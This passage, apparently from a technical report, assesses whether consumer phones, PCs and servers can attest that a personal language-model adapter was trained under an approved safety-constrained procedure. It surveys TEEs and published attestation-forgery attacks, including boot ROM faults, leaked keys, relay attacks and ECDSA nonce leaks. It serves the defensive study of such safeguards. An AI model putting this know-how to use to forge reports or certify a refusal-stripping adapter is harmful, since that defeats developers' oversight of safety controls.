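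SLAPP, the system for small sensors by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, comes closest to a solution. It ties each reading to the sensing function that produced it. The secure part of the chip stores a hash of the dataset. Before the sensing function adds a reading, the chip checks that the dataset still matches this hash, and afterwards it stores a new hash. The training function makes the same check before it starts. If other software has changed the dataset, the chip does not produce a valid proof.

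The SLAPP prototype was a smart electricity meter with 256 KB of memory that stored 120 hourly readings and trained a network of eight neurons to forecast demand. Training took about three seconds. In further tests with larger datasets, SLAPP added around 3% to the running time. It detected simulated attacks on both the stored readings and the finished model.

The proof shows that each reading came from the meter's sensing function, but not that the reading reflects the household's normal behaviour. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude attacks that manipulate what the sensor measures. For example, someone can skew the model with genuine readings by leaving a heater on all night.

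This kind of manipulation is easy and free with typed text. A protected keyboard could prove that somebody typed a message on a particular phone, but not who typed it or whether they were writing to a friend or making up training examples.

A message history also comes from many sources. People dictate, paste text, accept automatic corrections, restore backups and synchronise messages between devices. Other people write about half of each conversation. A meter needs one trusted sensing function, but a phone would need one for each of these sources, and a malicious app could exploit any source that lacked one. The developer could accept only text from the protected keyboard, but the adapter would miss much of what its owner wanted it to learn.

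Deletion is another difficulty. SLAPP's training data grow by one reading at a time, but a phone has to let its owner delete messages, and the stored hash would have to change with each deletion. An owner could steer the adapter's training by choosing which messages to delete, even though every remaining message would be genuine.

Proof of origin would therefore help mainly against malicious apps that plant messages. If an owner types 300 dangerous requests and a helpful answer to each, those examples are the owner's own words. The data filter and the safety constraint would have to stop them from weakening the adapter's refusals.

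## Which consumer devices could produce such a report

To attest training on someone's phone or PC, a developer has to run its own program in isolation from the rest of the device and get a signed report that identifies the program. Most consumer devices can sign a report, but it usually describes a key, an app's publisher or the software that started the machine. Among phones, Android comes closest to meeting both conditions, but so far only for apps that the phone's maker has installed. Recent Windows PCs meet both in principle, but nobody appears to have trained a language model on one this way.

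### Android key attestation

Android has two attestation systems. The older one, key attestation, lets a server confirm that a cryptographic key is stored in a phone's secure hardware. The phone returns a chain of certificates that normally leads to Google's root key. One certificate describes the key's properties and the state the phone started in. GrapheneOS wants app developers to use this system instead of Play Integrity.

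Nearly every recent Android phone has key attestation, which has been required since Android 8.0, according to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. The Android Open Source Project's Android 17 rules for device makers require secure hardware to protect the signing key and do the signing. Phones that launch with Android 16 or later generate their own attestation keys and fetch only the certificates for them over the network, because keys installed at the factory sometimes leaked.

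Building personal training on key attestation alone would require the developer to trust the whole operating system, which a TEE is supposed to make unnecessary. An ordinary app would train the adapter, write the manifest and sign it with an attested key. The key's certificate can identify the app by its name and its publisher's signature, but Android supplies that identity, and the certificate contains no hash of the running code. Malware that took over the operating system after startup could turn off the safety constraint, or have the key sign a manifest for a different adapter, and the certificates would still be valid.

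### Protected virtual machines

The newer system attests a protected virtual machine, whose memory the main operating system cannot read or change. The Android Virtualization Framework provides these machines and runs only on 64-bit Arm devices, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*. They usually run Microdroid, a cut-down version of Android that loads the developer's program from an app package.

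The standard hypervisor, pKVM, is a program that runs with more privilege than the operating system and keeps each virtual machine separate by controlling which memory each system can use. When a protected virtual machine starts, Android gives it some memory, and pKVM blocks Android from accessing that memory until the machine stops. pKVM then wipes the memory before returning it to Android. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* explains that other components that can access memory without going through the main processor need a similar barrier.

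The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* splits attestation into two stages, with a small intermediate virtual machine between the phone and the server. For personal training, the first stage would be:

1. The phone starts the intermediate machine, which sends its startup certificates to a provisioning server, such as Google's. Each stage of startup has measured the next and issued a certificate for it.
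2. The server checks that the chain begins with a key that the phone's maker registered at the factory. It also looks for a marker that distinguishes the intermediate machine from any other virtual machine.

The second stage attests the training program:

3. The training program, in its own protected virtual machine, requests attestation and supplies the developer's nonce.
4. The intermediate machine compares the training machine's startup certificates with its own, to confirm that it is running in the expected environment on the same phone.
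5. The training program receives a private key that nothing else on the phone knows, with a certificate chain for the matching public key.

The last certificate in that chain serves as the attestation report and has three fields. The first holds the nonce. The second shows whether the virtual machine is secure, and is true only if every stage of startup ran in its normal mode. The third lists every app package and system module the machine loaded, each with its name, security version, code hash, and a hash identifying its signer.

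Personal training needs the code hash because it identifies the exact program. A developer who checked only the signer would accept any program that signer had ever signed for this purpose, including an old version with a faulty data filter. The base model would probably be too large to ship inside the app package, so the program would have to hash the model while reading it, as in the earlier protocol.

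Guo, Vaswani and colleagues' objection to session keys applies here, because the training program holds a private key in its own memory, where a side-channel attack might expose it. The program could avoid using a private key by waiting until training ends and then supplying the hash of the finished manifest in place of the nonce. The manifest already contains the nonce, so the developer could still check that the run was recent. But the intermediate machine would still need its own signing key.

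### Who can start a protected virtual machine

Apps from an app store cannot start protected virtual machines because, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API*, the necessary permission is unavailable to third-party apps. In Android 14 only privileged system apps could have it, and Android 15 extended it to all preinstalled apps. Anyone can grant the permission to another app from a connected computer, though the documentation offers this for development. Enthusiasts might do this to set up an assistant, but few other owners would.

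Phone makers and companies whose apps they preinstall could use the system today. For example, Google could attest personal training in its own keyboard, while a small company with an open model would need an agreement with each manufacturer.

Saving partial results is also difficult. A protected virtual machine can keep encrypted storage between runs, but the same documentation warns that a powerful attacker could restore an earlier version of that storage. In Android 14, updating the app changed the machine's secret key, so an update during a training run would have made the saved progress unreadable.

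Google's *2026 android security paper* (2026) describes a newer component, Secretkeeper, which protects a machine's secrets against rollback and lets the machine keep them through authorised upgrades. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) still describes this protection as experimental. A developer could avoid the problem by requiring each run to finish in one session.

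### Which phones have them

Android manufacturers don't have to include the framework, and those that do may support protected virtual machines, unprotected ones or both. Unprotected machines are unsuitable here because Android can read and change their memory. Remote attestation is "strongly recommended" from Android 15 but not required. It supports only Microdroid, so the other systems that Google lets manufacturers run in protected virtual machines can't obtain this kind of report.

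Google's phones are the best-documented examples. The Android Open Source Project's *Getting started with Android Virtualization Framework* lists the Pixel 6 and 7 families, the Pixel Fold and the Pixel Tablet. On the Pixel 6, the framework is off by default, and the instructions for enabling it begin with unlocking the bootloader. A developer who checked the startup state would probably treat an unlocked bootloader as a reason to reject the phone.

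Support on other brands has probably grown since 2024. Slashdot's *Android 15's Virtual Machine Mandate is Aimed at Improving Security* relays a report by Android Authority that Google would require the framework on all mobile chipsets launching with Android 15. The mandate covers chips from Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung, but a phone with a supported chip may still not offer protected machines and their attestation.

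Phones can also differ in the software that enforces isolation. In an undated post co-written by Heragu, Qualcomm's engineers say they replaced pKVM with their own hypervisor, Gunyah. The change matters because Google's strongest evidence that protected virtual machines are secure is about pKVM.

In August 2025, pKVM achieved Level 5 of SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices. According to SecurityWeek, Level 1 is a self-assessment and Level 5 is the highest. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* reports that the laboratory Dekra tested the hypervisor against skilled, well-funded attackers, including some with insider knowledge. Google plans to require manufacturers to meet the same standard for isolation, and lists AI that works on highly personal data among the intended uses.

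The certificate is good evidence that malware would struggle to get past pKVM. It doesn't cover bugs in the developer's training program, and it is weaker evidence of protection against an owner who attacks the phone's memory chips. Kuhne and colleagues point out that Android phones normally leave main memory unencrypted to save power and time. Even if a phone did encrypt it, Android and the protected virtual machines would share one key.

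### TrustZone and Arm's newer design

TrustZone, the TEE on most Android phones, would avoid some of these problems, but its secure side is closed to most developers. Kuhne and colleagues describe it as static, because the manufacturer typically decides in advance which programs can run there. Arm likewise describes it as a place for first-party secure software. An ordinary app can use one of these programs to protect a key or check a fingerprint, but it can't load its own training program.

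Arm announced a more flexible design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in 2021. It lets a running phone or server create isolated virtual machines, called realms. Firmware controls which memory belongs to a realm, and a small trusted program measures the realm's contents and produces its attestation reports. Chips with the right encryption hardware can encrypt each realm's memory with its own key.

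CCA would suit personal training well, but no phone has it. *RealmEye* (August 2026) states that no commercial hardware with CCA is available. Researchers have therefore worked with emulators and with boards that imitate parts of the design.

Kuhne and colleagues used both to build Aster, a version of Android that runs its protected virtual machines as realms. Of the 18 security requirements that Android sets for these machines, CCA met six without changes, six needed small changes, and six needed changes to the security architecture. Aster meets all 18, and it added little running time in tests that included generating keys and one-time passwords. The tests didn't include anything as demanding as training a language model.

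Aster would strengthen isolation but would not open it to outside developers. It keeps a list of the virtual machines that the manufacturer has authorised and starts only those. A company with an approved training procedure would still need the manufacturer's permission to run it.

Samsung's open-source project Islet is less restrictive. Its *Extending Confidential Computing for Android* explicitly includes apps from app stores. A developer moves only the sensitive part of an app into a realm, and the rest of the app calls it like any other Android service. In the demonstration, a small question-answering model ran inside a realm, which had to attest itself before it could download the model. The demonstration used virtual Android devices, so it shows that the software works but not how fast it would run on a real phone.

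In work for Samsung Research, Ozkan and Jeong (2026, *From Pixels To Agents*) measured the overhead of running AI models in emulated realms. Answering requests took up to 10% longer. Loading a model had an overhead of up to 90%, most of which they could remove by reserving memory for the model during system setup. They also propose attaching several confidential adapters to one public base model, with each adapter encrypted for a particular virtual machine. They ran existing models but didn't train any, and timings from an emulator are only a rough guide to real hardware.

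### iPhones and Macs

Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor that protects keys and biometric data and runs Apple's own software. Outside developers can use it to create a key and sign data with that key, but Apple doesn't appear to offer a way to load their own code onto it.

App Attest, which Apple introduced in 2020 and is now extending to the Mac, helps a developer's server check that it is communicating with the developer's app. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and an app with a particular identifier. The app can then sign messages with the key, so it could sign the hash of an adapter it had trained.

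The certificate identifies the app by its developer and name, and doesn't include a hash of its code. On an iPhone this identity is fairly informative, because the operating system normally refuses to run code without an accepted signature. But this again depends on the operating system not being compromised, and according to Apple's documentation, App Attest cannot reliably detect a compromised one. App Attest would help a developer reject requests from imitation apps, but it wouldn't prove which training program ran.

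Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers already provide the kind of attestation that personal training needs, and Apple could presumably build something similar for iPhones. Until it does, an outside developer is probably better off training iPhone users' adapters on an attested server.

### PCs

Most recent PCs have a TPM, partly because Windows 11 requires one. As the PC starts, each component measures the next and sends the result to the TPM, which adds it to a running hash, much like EXIA's chain of inputs. The TPM can sign the final hash, and a verifier can compare that hash with a log of everything that was loaded. Software can add to the running hash but cannot reset it without restarting the PC.

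Intel (2026) offers TPM functions inside its chips, which removes the exposed connection between a separate TPM and the processor. Its business PCs can use startup logs to attest their condition. Linux can also log programs that it runs after startup, so the log could include a training program's hash. The program would still have no protection from the operating system, which could alter the program's memory after recording the hash.

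Windows offers something closer to a TEE, called virtualization-based security (VBS) enclaves, which use the Windows hypervisor to isolate part of an app from the rest of the system. Outside developers can use them on recent versions of Windows 11. An enclave can obtain a signed report of its identity, and a verifier can use the TPM's log to check that the signing key belongs to a properly started Windows system. In principle, this meets both of the developer's conditions. However, nobody appears to have published a language-model training system that uses VBS enclaves, and their memory and speed would need testing.

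Intel included SGX, a hardware security feature, in many of its consumer processors from 2015. It let a developer load code into a protected area of memory, called an enclave, and get a report identifying that code. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer Core chips starting with the 11th generation. The remaining SGX PCs are getting old, and most have only 128 MB of protected memory, part of which SGX uses for its own records.

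Intel's newer TEE, TDX, protects whole virtual machines and has room for a language model. Intel lists it only for Xeon processors, beginning with certain third-generation models. The list includes Xeon W workstation processors, so a few people may have a suitable machine. AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, is for EPYC server processors. AMD's consumer Ryzen chips don't have it, although some business versions can encrypt their memory.

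NVIDIA sells data-centre GPUs that can attest themselves, including the H100 that Chantasantitam and colleagues used, but its GeForce gaming cards cannot. The processor must also support a secure connection to the GPU. Intel's system for this needs a Xeon 6 server chip and a GPU that supports the same protocol. A gaming PC may be the fastest computer in the house, but its graphics card would have to work outside any TEE.

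### Whether a model fits

The earlier example used a three-billion-parameter base model. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 1.5\ \text{GB}$$

Training needs somewhat more. The 5.5-million-parameter adapter takes 11 MB, its gradients take another 11 MB, and a common optimizer keeps two running averages that take 44 MB. The program must also remember some intermediate values from each layer. With eight messages of about 25 tokens each, storing only the input to each layer takes

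$$200 \times 3{,}072 \times 28 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 34\ \text{MB}$$

The program can recompute the other values as needed. Predicting the next token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes roughly another 100 MB. With some allowance for the operating system and temporary values, the total is about 2 GB. The program can switch the adapter off to get the base model's response, so the safety constraint doesn't require a second copy of the model.

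TrustZone's secure memory is far too small for this training. Manufacturers choose its size, usually tens of megabytes. Even the adapter, its gradients and the running averages wouldn't fit in 32 MB.

Researchers have trained models in such small spaces by dividing the work. *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) used TEEs on phones and servers to hide model updates in federated learning. It trained the model one layer at a time inside the TEE, freezing each layer before starting the next. This took about half as many rounds of communication as ordinary federated learning, but increased the devices' processor time by up to about 15%, memory use by 18% and energy use by 21%.

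Those experiments used small image classifiers and a development board on which researchers can install their own TrustZone programs. A language model is much harder to divide. A three-billion-parameter model with 28 equal layers has about 107 million parameters per layer, which take up 54 MB at 4 bits each. A single layer would overflow a 32 MB TEE before training began. Training the layers separately would also change the approved procedure, since an adapter normally adjusts many layers together.

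A protected virtual machine is a more realistic place to train. The app that starts it sets its maximum memory, and the Android Open Source Project's documentation gives no fixed limit. But on a phone with 8 GB, the training program would take about a quarter of the memory. Android can't move this memory to disk, and it may kill the virtual machine if the phone runs short of memory. The program would therefore have to run while the phone was idle or save its progress regularly.

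Ozkan and Jeong expect devices to have at most 12 to 16 GB of memory and recommend small, heavily compressed models. Such a model with one billion parameters would need only 0.5 GB for its weights, which would make attested training possible on more phones.

### Whether the fast processor is available

Memory may be less of an obstacle than speed. A phone would normally use its graphics or neural processor for this much arithmetic, but the Android Open Source Project lists neither among the virtual devices for protected virtual machines. The list, which isn't exhaustive, includes storage, a clock and a connection to Android. The architecture also allows a virtual machine to control a physical device directly if the phone has suitable hardware, but an outside developer can't assume that a neural processor will be available.

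The training program might therefore have to run on the main processor. In the earlier example, three passes over 4,000 messages come to about 300,000 tokens. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about three times as many, because the program runs the model forward, recomputes the values it discarded, and then works backward. The total is 18 billion operations per token, or $5.4 \times 10^{15}$ for the whole run.

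If the phone's main processor sustained 100 billion operations per second, the run would take 15 hours, plus the time needed to check the safety prompts. A processor ten times as fast would finish the run in an hour and a half. These speeds are assumptions, and phones slow down when they get hot, but the difference is large enough to determine whether training fits into one night.

Arm's CCA wouldn't solve this by itself. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a CCA realm protects only work on the main processor, though a research prototype called ACAI has extended realms to accelerators on the same device.

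Until phones support something similar, a developer could leave the fast processor outside the protected virtual machine and check a random sample of its work. This would bring back the problems with sampling, including that it could miss a single step altered by the owner. It might also save less time than expected, because each check would run on the slower processor. Checking 60 of the 1,500 steps would take about 36 minutes at the speed assumed above. The developer could instead use a smaller model, fewer messages or several nights of training.

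### How many devices qualify

| Platform | Can an outside developer run its own code in isolation? | Does the report identify that code? | Is there room for a three-billion-parameter model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | No, the app relies on Android | Only the app's name and publisher | Yes, in ordinary memory |
| Android protected virtual machine | Only through a preinstalled app | Yes | Probably, with 8 GB or more |
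| TrustZone | No, the manufacturer chooses the programs | Not for outside code | No |
| Arm CCA | In prototypes, but not yet on phones | Yes | Probably |
| Apple's App Attest | No, the app relies on Apple's operating system | Only the app's identity | Yes, in ordinary memory |
| PC with a TPM | No | Only if the startup log includes it | Yes, in ordinary memory |
| Windows VBS enclave | Yes, on recent Windows 11 | Yes | Untested |
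| Older PC with SGX | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xeon with TDX or EPYC with SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Yes, but these are servers and workstations |
| Gaming graphics card | No | No | Often, but outside any TEE |

Almost no phones qualify today if the software is an ordinary app from an independent developer. More qualify if manufacturers cooperate, but nobody seems to publish a count of phones with working attestation for protected virtual machines.

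A rough ceiling is possible. Kuhne and colleagues put Android's share of mobile phones at more than 70%. Suppose that owners bought half of the phones now in use in 2025 or 2026, and that between a quarter and a half of the Android phones among them have a chipset new enough for the Android 15 mandate. Then

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \approx 9\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 18\%$$

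of all phones have a chipset that must support the framework. Some older Pixels would add slightly to this. But some of these phones may offer only unprotected virtual machines or leave out remote attestation, and cheaper models may lack the memory. The true figure is therefore probably below 18%, and could be well below 9%.

The share of PCs that could produce such a report is harder to estimate. Hardware TEEs that could hold the model are found almost only in servers and workstations, so probably well under 1% of home computers have one. VBS enclaves could raise the share considerably, since they need only a recent version of Windows 11 and a PC that supports its hypervisor. However, someone would first have to show that a language model can be trained in one.

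## Whether someone holding a phone or PC can forge its reports

On-device attestation relies on evidence from hardware held by the person being checked. That person can open the phone, keep it on old software and repeat a failed attack thousands of times without anyone noticing. Someone who controls a phone but hasn't copied its attestation key can make only that phone sign false reports, while someone with a copy of the key can sign them on any computer.

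Published attacks on consumer devices support much of this argument. Researchers have taken complete control of a recent phone chip, and others have extracted attestation keys from an older PC. But leaks of Android keys seem to come mainly from careless handling by manufacturers.

### A permanent fault in a phone chip

Ledger sells hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. In December 2025, its research team, the Donjon, published an attack on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a processor used in many Android phones. According to Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025), the team disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses as it started up and gained full control before Android loaded.

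The attack targeted the boot ROM, which holds the first code the chip runs. This code has the highest privilege on the processor and decides what loads next. Google's certificate for pKVM, the hypervisor that isolates protected virtual machines, offers no assurance against this attack because the attacker takes over before any hypervisor starts.

An attacker has to open the phone and connect its main board to laboratory equipment, though the Donjon's specialised tools are open source. Each attempt takes about a second and works between 0.1% and 1% of the time, so success takes roughly 2 to 17 minutes on average. The team took about three months to develop the attack. No update can fix phones already sold, because the boot ROM is part of the silicon.

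MediaTek replied that such attacks were "out of scope" for a chip designed for consumer products, not for finance or specialised security hardware. Ledger has a commercial interest in showing that phones are insecure, but MediaTek did not dispute the finding. The reply also means that MediaTek does not promise the resistance to physical attack that a developer would need against an uncooperative owner.

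An owner with this much control could probably make the phone sign a false report, and might be able to read the secret behind its attestation keys. Ledger's Donjon team did not demonstrate either attack or report extracting an attestation key.

### A patched flaw in startup software

In March 2026, the Donjon disclosed a separate flaw that also affects the Dimensity 7300. The flaw is in the preloader, which runs after the boot ROM and can be updated by manufacturers. Exploiting it requires only a USB connection. *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the team connected a Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and broke its basic security within 45 seconds, without starting Android. The team recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases for several cryptocurrency wallets.

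MediaTek (2026) rated the flaw as medium severity, described it as a logic error that could expose identifiers unique to the device, and listed 35 affected chips. *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), CERT.hr's entry in a national vulnerability database, records a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. A loss of confidentiality can still undermine attestation, because anyone who learns a signing key can forge reports signed with it.

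Trustonic, whose TEE software runs on some MediaTek chips, denied that its software was at fault. It said the same version had no such problem on other companies' chips, according to Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*. Trustonic also said that MediaTek had sent phone makers a fix on 5 January.

None of these accounts mentions attestation keys, but the flaw could have put them at risk. It exposed secrets used for encryption, and many phones store attestation keys in encrypted files that only the phone's secure hardware can unlock. It is unknown whether the exposed secrets would also unlock an attestation key.

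The patch protects a phone's owner from thieves more than it protects a developer from the owner, who can decline the update or extract the phone's secrets before installing it. The developer can reject phones with old software, but anyone who has the attestation key can write a recent patch level into a forged report.

### An SGX key from a low-cost PC chip

On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from an Intel Gemini Lake chip. Gemini Lake is a family of low-cost Pentium and Celeron processors that support SGX. According to Intel (2026), the wrapping key decrypts each device's individual SGX key.

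This extended work from 2024, when Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies extracted an SGX root key. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* explains that SGX derives another key from its root keys, and that Intel certifies this derived key for remote attestation. Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was still encrypted and, even if decrypted, would apply only to the individual system. The wrapping key removes the first obstacle, the encryption. Someone with the decrypted root keys could presumably derive the certified key and sign reports for programs that never ran, although nobody appears to have demonstrated a forged report this way.

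Intel says the researcher had physical access to test machines that lacked updates and a recommended factory setting, and used vulnerabilities dating as far back as 2017. Positive Technologies says its earlier attack on these chips needs only local access and no soldering. Neither company gives a cost or success rate. The chips are no longer produced but remain in mini-PCs and other devices.

Intel recommends installing the existing updates and correcting the factory setting, but said in its advisory in April that it "will not be providing additional mitigations" for these chips. Intel says it has made informational changes to its attestation service, which now refers to the advisory for the first affected version of the chip. A developer who ignored that reference would probably keep accepting reports from these machines. Intel says that TDX, its newer TEE, is unaffected.

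Gemini Lake PCs have far too little protected memory to train a language model. But forging a report doesn't require any training, so a developer would have to reject reports from processors that could not have done the training.

SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated consumer PC running PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to protect the keys for Blu-ray discs. PowerDVD accepted machines with known SGX vulnerabilities because requiring every customer to update their firmware was impractical. A developer of personal adapters would face the same choice between turning away customers and trusting vulnerable hardware.

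### Android's leaked factory keys

Many older Android phones received their attestation keys in the factory. Google (2019) required makers of phones with Android 8.0 or higher to install a "batch" key, which many phones shared. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for services that verify attestation, explains that sharing keys protected privacy. Apps could have tracked a phone that signed with its own permanent key.

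Manufacturers often encrypt the key separately for each phone, so a copied key file won't work on another phone. Android's development software can accept unencrypted keys for testing. Google forbids these in phones on sale, but it can't fully automate checking for them and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits. If a manufacturer or supplier uses unencrypted keys anyway, someone can copy one from a phone and install it on others. A-SIT Plus cautions against assuming that every factory key can leak this way.

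Revoking a shared key also blocks every honest owner whose phone uses it. Those owners could not fix the problem themselves and needed the manufacturer to do it, according to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*.

Owners of older Pixel phones may have experienced something similar. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints that unmodified Pixel 4-era phones had failed Google's integrity checks and lost contactless payments, even after a factory reset. According to one support message, the number affected was 17,000 and there was no fix. A volunteer expert on Google's forum alleged that Google had revoked trust in the Pixel 4 range because of severe security issues. Google had not confirmed this, and an apparent support reply instead cited stricter payment requirements.

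The harm to honest owners also affects how quickly Google revokes a leaked key. Android Developers says that Google typically revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak, but that the timing depends partly on how many devices are affected. A key shared by many devices may therefore stay valid for longer.

Discovering a leaked key can take longer than revoking it. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that openly traded keys often last from days to a couple of weeks. Licel, which sells fraud detection, reports in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) that it sees criminals using leaked keys on average two months before they are revoked. Licel benefits from making the official revocation list look slow, but a thief who uses a key quietly could plausibly keep it longer than one who sells copies.

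### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's replacement for shared factory keys is called Remote Key Provisioning. As Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, explains, it gives each phone a permanent identity without letting apps see it:

1. The phone generates a unique key pair in its secure hardware. The manufacturer sends Google only the public half.
2. Once online, the phone generates fresh attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
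3. Google checks the signature and issues certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months.
4. The phone gives each app a different attestation key, and requests more certificates when the old ones expire or run out.

The factory no longer handles private keys, which removes the source of the earlier leaks. Google can also revoke a key without disabling thousands of other phones. If a software flaw compromises a phone, Google can stop issuing certificates to it until the owner installs a fix.

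This helps personal training in particular because, according to Google's design document *Remote Provisioning HAL*, Android's attestation for protected virtual machines gets its keys the same way. Someone with a leaked factory key can forge the older key attestation but can't use that key to sign a protected virtual machine's report.

The remaining weak point is the phone's permanent secret, from which it derives its other identity keys. In the more secure versions of the design, only the boot ROM and closely related code can read that secret. This protects well against malware, but the Dimensity 7300 attack gives an owner control of the boot ROM. On a phone with both that fault and this design, the owner might be able to copy the secret and impersonate the phone. Short expiry dates wouldn't stop this, because the owner could keep requesting new certificates until Google refused to certify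 the phone.

Google's privacy protections may make that refusal harder. Bires says that Google separates its servers so that it cannot match an attestation key to the phone that requested it. A developer who noticed a misused key could get its certificate revoked, but Google might not know which phone to refuse next time.

Google also introduced a new root key in 2026. Since 10 April, phones with Remote Key Provisioning have used only the new root, while older phones with factory keys stay on the old one indefinitely, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*. The change did not invalidate the leaked keys, but developers can now exclude them more easily by accepting only the new root. Doing so also rejects every phone that still has a factory key.

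### One phone answering for another

An owner with a second phone can mislead a developer without breaking any secure hardware or using a stolen key. In a relay attack, a modified phone receives an attestation request and passes it to an unmodified phone, which returns a genuine answer. The modified phone then presents that answer as its own. Le Guevel (2026) demonstrated this against Android key attestation as a way for security analysts to study apps on modified phones.

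Relaying to an unmodified phone doesn't help an attacker much if the report includes the adapter's hash and the isolated training program writes that hash itself. If the unmodified phone runs the approved program and signs the result, the adapter went through the approved procedure, and the developer is wrong only about which phone trained it.

The rule that only certified adapters load is more vulnerable. If a cloud service asks for a fresh report from the runtime before each session, the unmodified phone could supply it while the modified phone runs an unapproved adapter. To prevent this, the service could encrypt its replies so that reading them requires a key that exists only inside the attested runtime. The modified phone could not read them, provided the runtime kept the key in a TEE.

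### How many reports a stolen key can forge

If a thief forges $r$ reports a day and the key works for $t$ days before someone detects the theft and revokes it, the number of forged reports is

$$F = r \times t$$

Suppose 100,000 phones share a factory key, and a thief runs a service that uses it to forge 500 reports a day. The thief can forge 7,000 reports if the key lasts 14 days and 30,000 if it lasts 60 days.

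Now suppose that each phone has its own key and the developer accepts one adapter per phone per day, which is enough for nightly training:

| | Key shared by 100,000 phones | Key for one phone, limited to one report a day |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reports in 14 days | 7,000 | 14 |
| Forged reports in 60 days | 30,000 | 60 |
| Other phones blocked by revocation | about 100,000 | none |

The limit is what reduces the number of forged reports, and a developer couldn't apply it to a shared key without also blocking honest owners. Even without a limit, a separate key makes abuse easier to notice, because no honest owner trains 500 adapters a day on one phone. If 100,000 phones shared a key and each trained once a week, they would send about 14,300 genuine reports a day, and 500 forged ones would raise the total by only 3.5%.

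To forge 500 reports a day under the limit, the thief would need the keys from 500 phones. At $200 per phone, the hardware alone would cost $100,000, and somebody would have to break into each one.

To enforce this limit, the developer must be able to recognise each phone over time, but Remote Key Provisioning deliberately rotates the keys that apps see. The developer could pin each phone's first key or use the per-developer tags of anonymous attestation.

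Counting forged reports can also understate the damage. One forged report could certify an adapter that removes the model's refusals, and thousands of people could then copy and use it, because any runtime will load a certified adapter. The developer should tie each certificate to one account or phone so that a copied adapter doesn't load elsewhere.

### What forgery means for each case

A well-meaning owner has no reason to forge reports. Their main risk is losing certification because someone else leaked a shared key, and Remote Key Provisioning largely removes that risk.

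Attested training is also fairly resistant to malicious software. The MediaTek attacks and, according to Intel, the Gemini Lake research required physical access to the device. Malware can use a leaked key from anywhere, but A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys poorly suited to mass attacks. The attackers would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and their own servers to sign the reports, and phishing is often cheaper. Pinning adds protection because, as GrapheneOS points out, it relies on the security of one phone's hardware instead of every key in the ecosystem.

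The defenders' best argument against an owner who wants to remove the safeguards is that forgery is now hard to do on a large scale. Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen attestation key works, per-phone limits reduce what each phone can sign, and every additional phone requires money and effort. Most owners will not open their phone and attack its processor to stop a model from refusing a few requests.

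Even if this reply is right, some owners will succeed in forging reports, and a developer can't identify them from their reports. The developer can reject phone models with known permanent faults, but this excludes every honest owner of those models and doesn't protect against undiscovered faults.

The incentive to forge a report depends on what it unlocks. An owner who is content with an open model has no need to forge a report, but if the report unlocks a valuable cloud service, even an expensive attack may be worthwhile. The developer of such a service should grant only limited access based on a phone's report and keep checking requests for misuse on the server.

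## Whether attested servers have held up under attack

Server TEEs have a poor record against determined researchers. Between October 2025 and November 2026, several teams forged attestation reports on both main server platforms, Intel's and AMD's. Some had to open the machine and fit a device that cost less than $1,000. Others needed only control of the server's software, which a data centre's operator already has.

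### Reading, altering and forging

An attack on a server TEE can let an attacker read the protected data, alter the computation or forge a report. If the attacker only reads the data, the owner's messages leak, but the adapter still went through the approved procedure and the report on it is true.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a software attack that changes how programs run inside AMD's confidential virtual machines. The hardware measures the training program only before it runs, so altering the computation afterward makes the attestation report misleading.

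An attacker who can forge reports can list the approved base model, filter and settings beside the hash of any adapter they like.

Only altering and forging directly defeat the developer's proof of procedure. But a leak turns into a forgery if the leaked secret is the attestation key. Intel and AMD servers sign reports with a scheme called ECDSA. To sign a report with hash $h$, the hardware picks a one-time secret number $k$, derives a public value $r$ from it, and computes

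$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod q$$

where $d$ is the private key and $q$ is a public constant. Everyone who receives the report can see $h$, $r$ and $s$. Anyone who also learns $k$ can rearrange the equation:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod q$$

One number leaked during one signature is therefore enough to reveal the private key.

Foreshadow, disclosed in August 2018, was an early attack in which researchers could forge attestation reports using leaked keys. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor works ahead on instructions it may not need, to read protected data, including SGX attestation keys, from an Intel processor's cache. SGX used anonymous signatures at the time, so a single stolen key cast doubt on every SGX machine. Intel responded with software updates and new keys.

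### Memory that encrypts the same way every time

Three attacks from 2025 (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They depend on a change chip makers made when they moved TEEs from PCs to servers.

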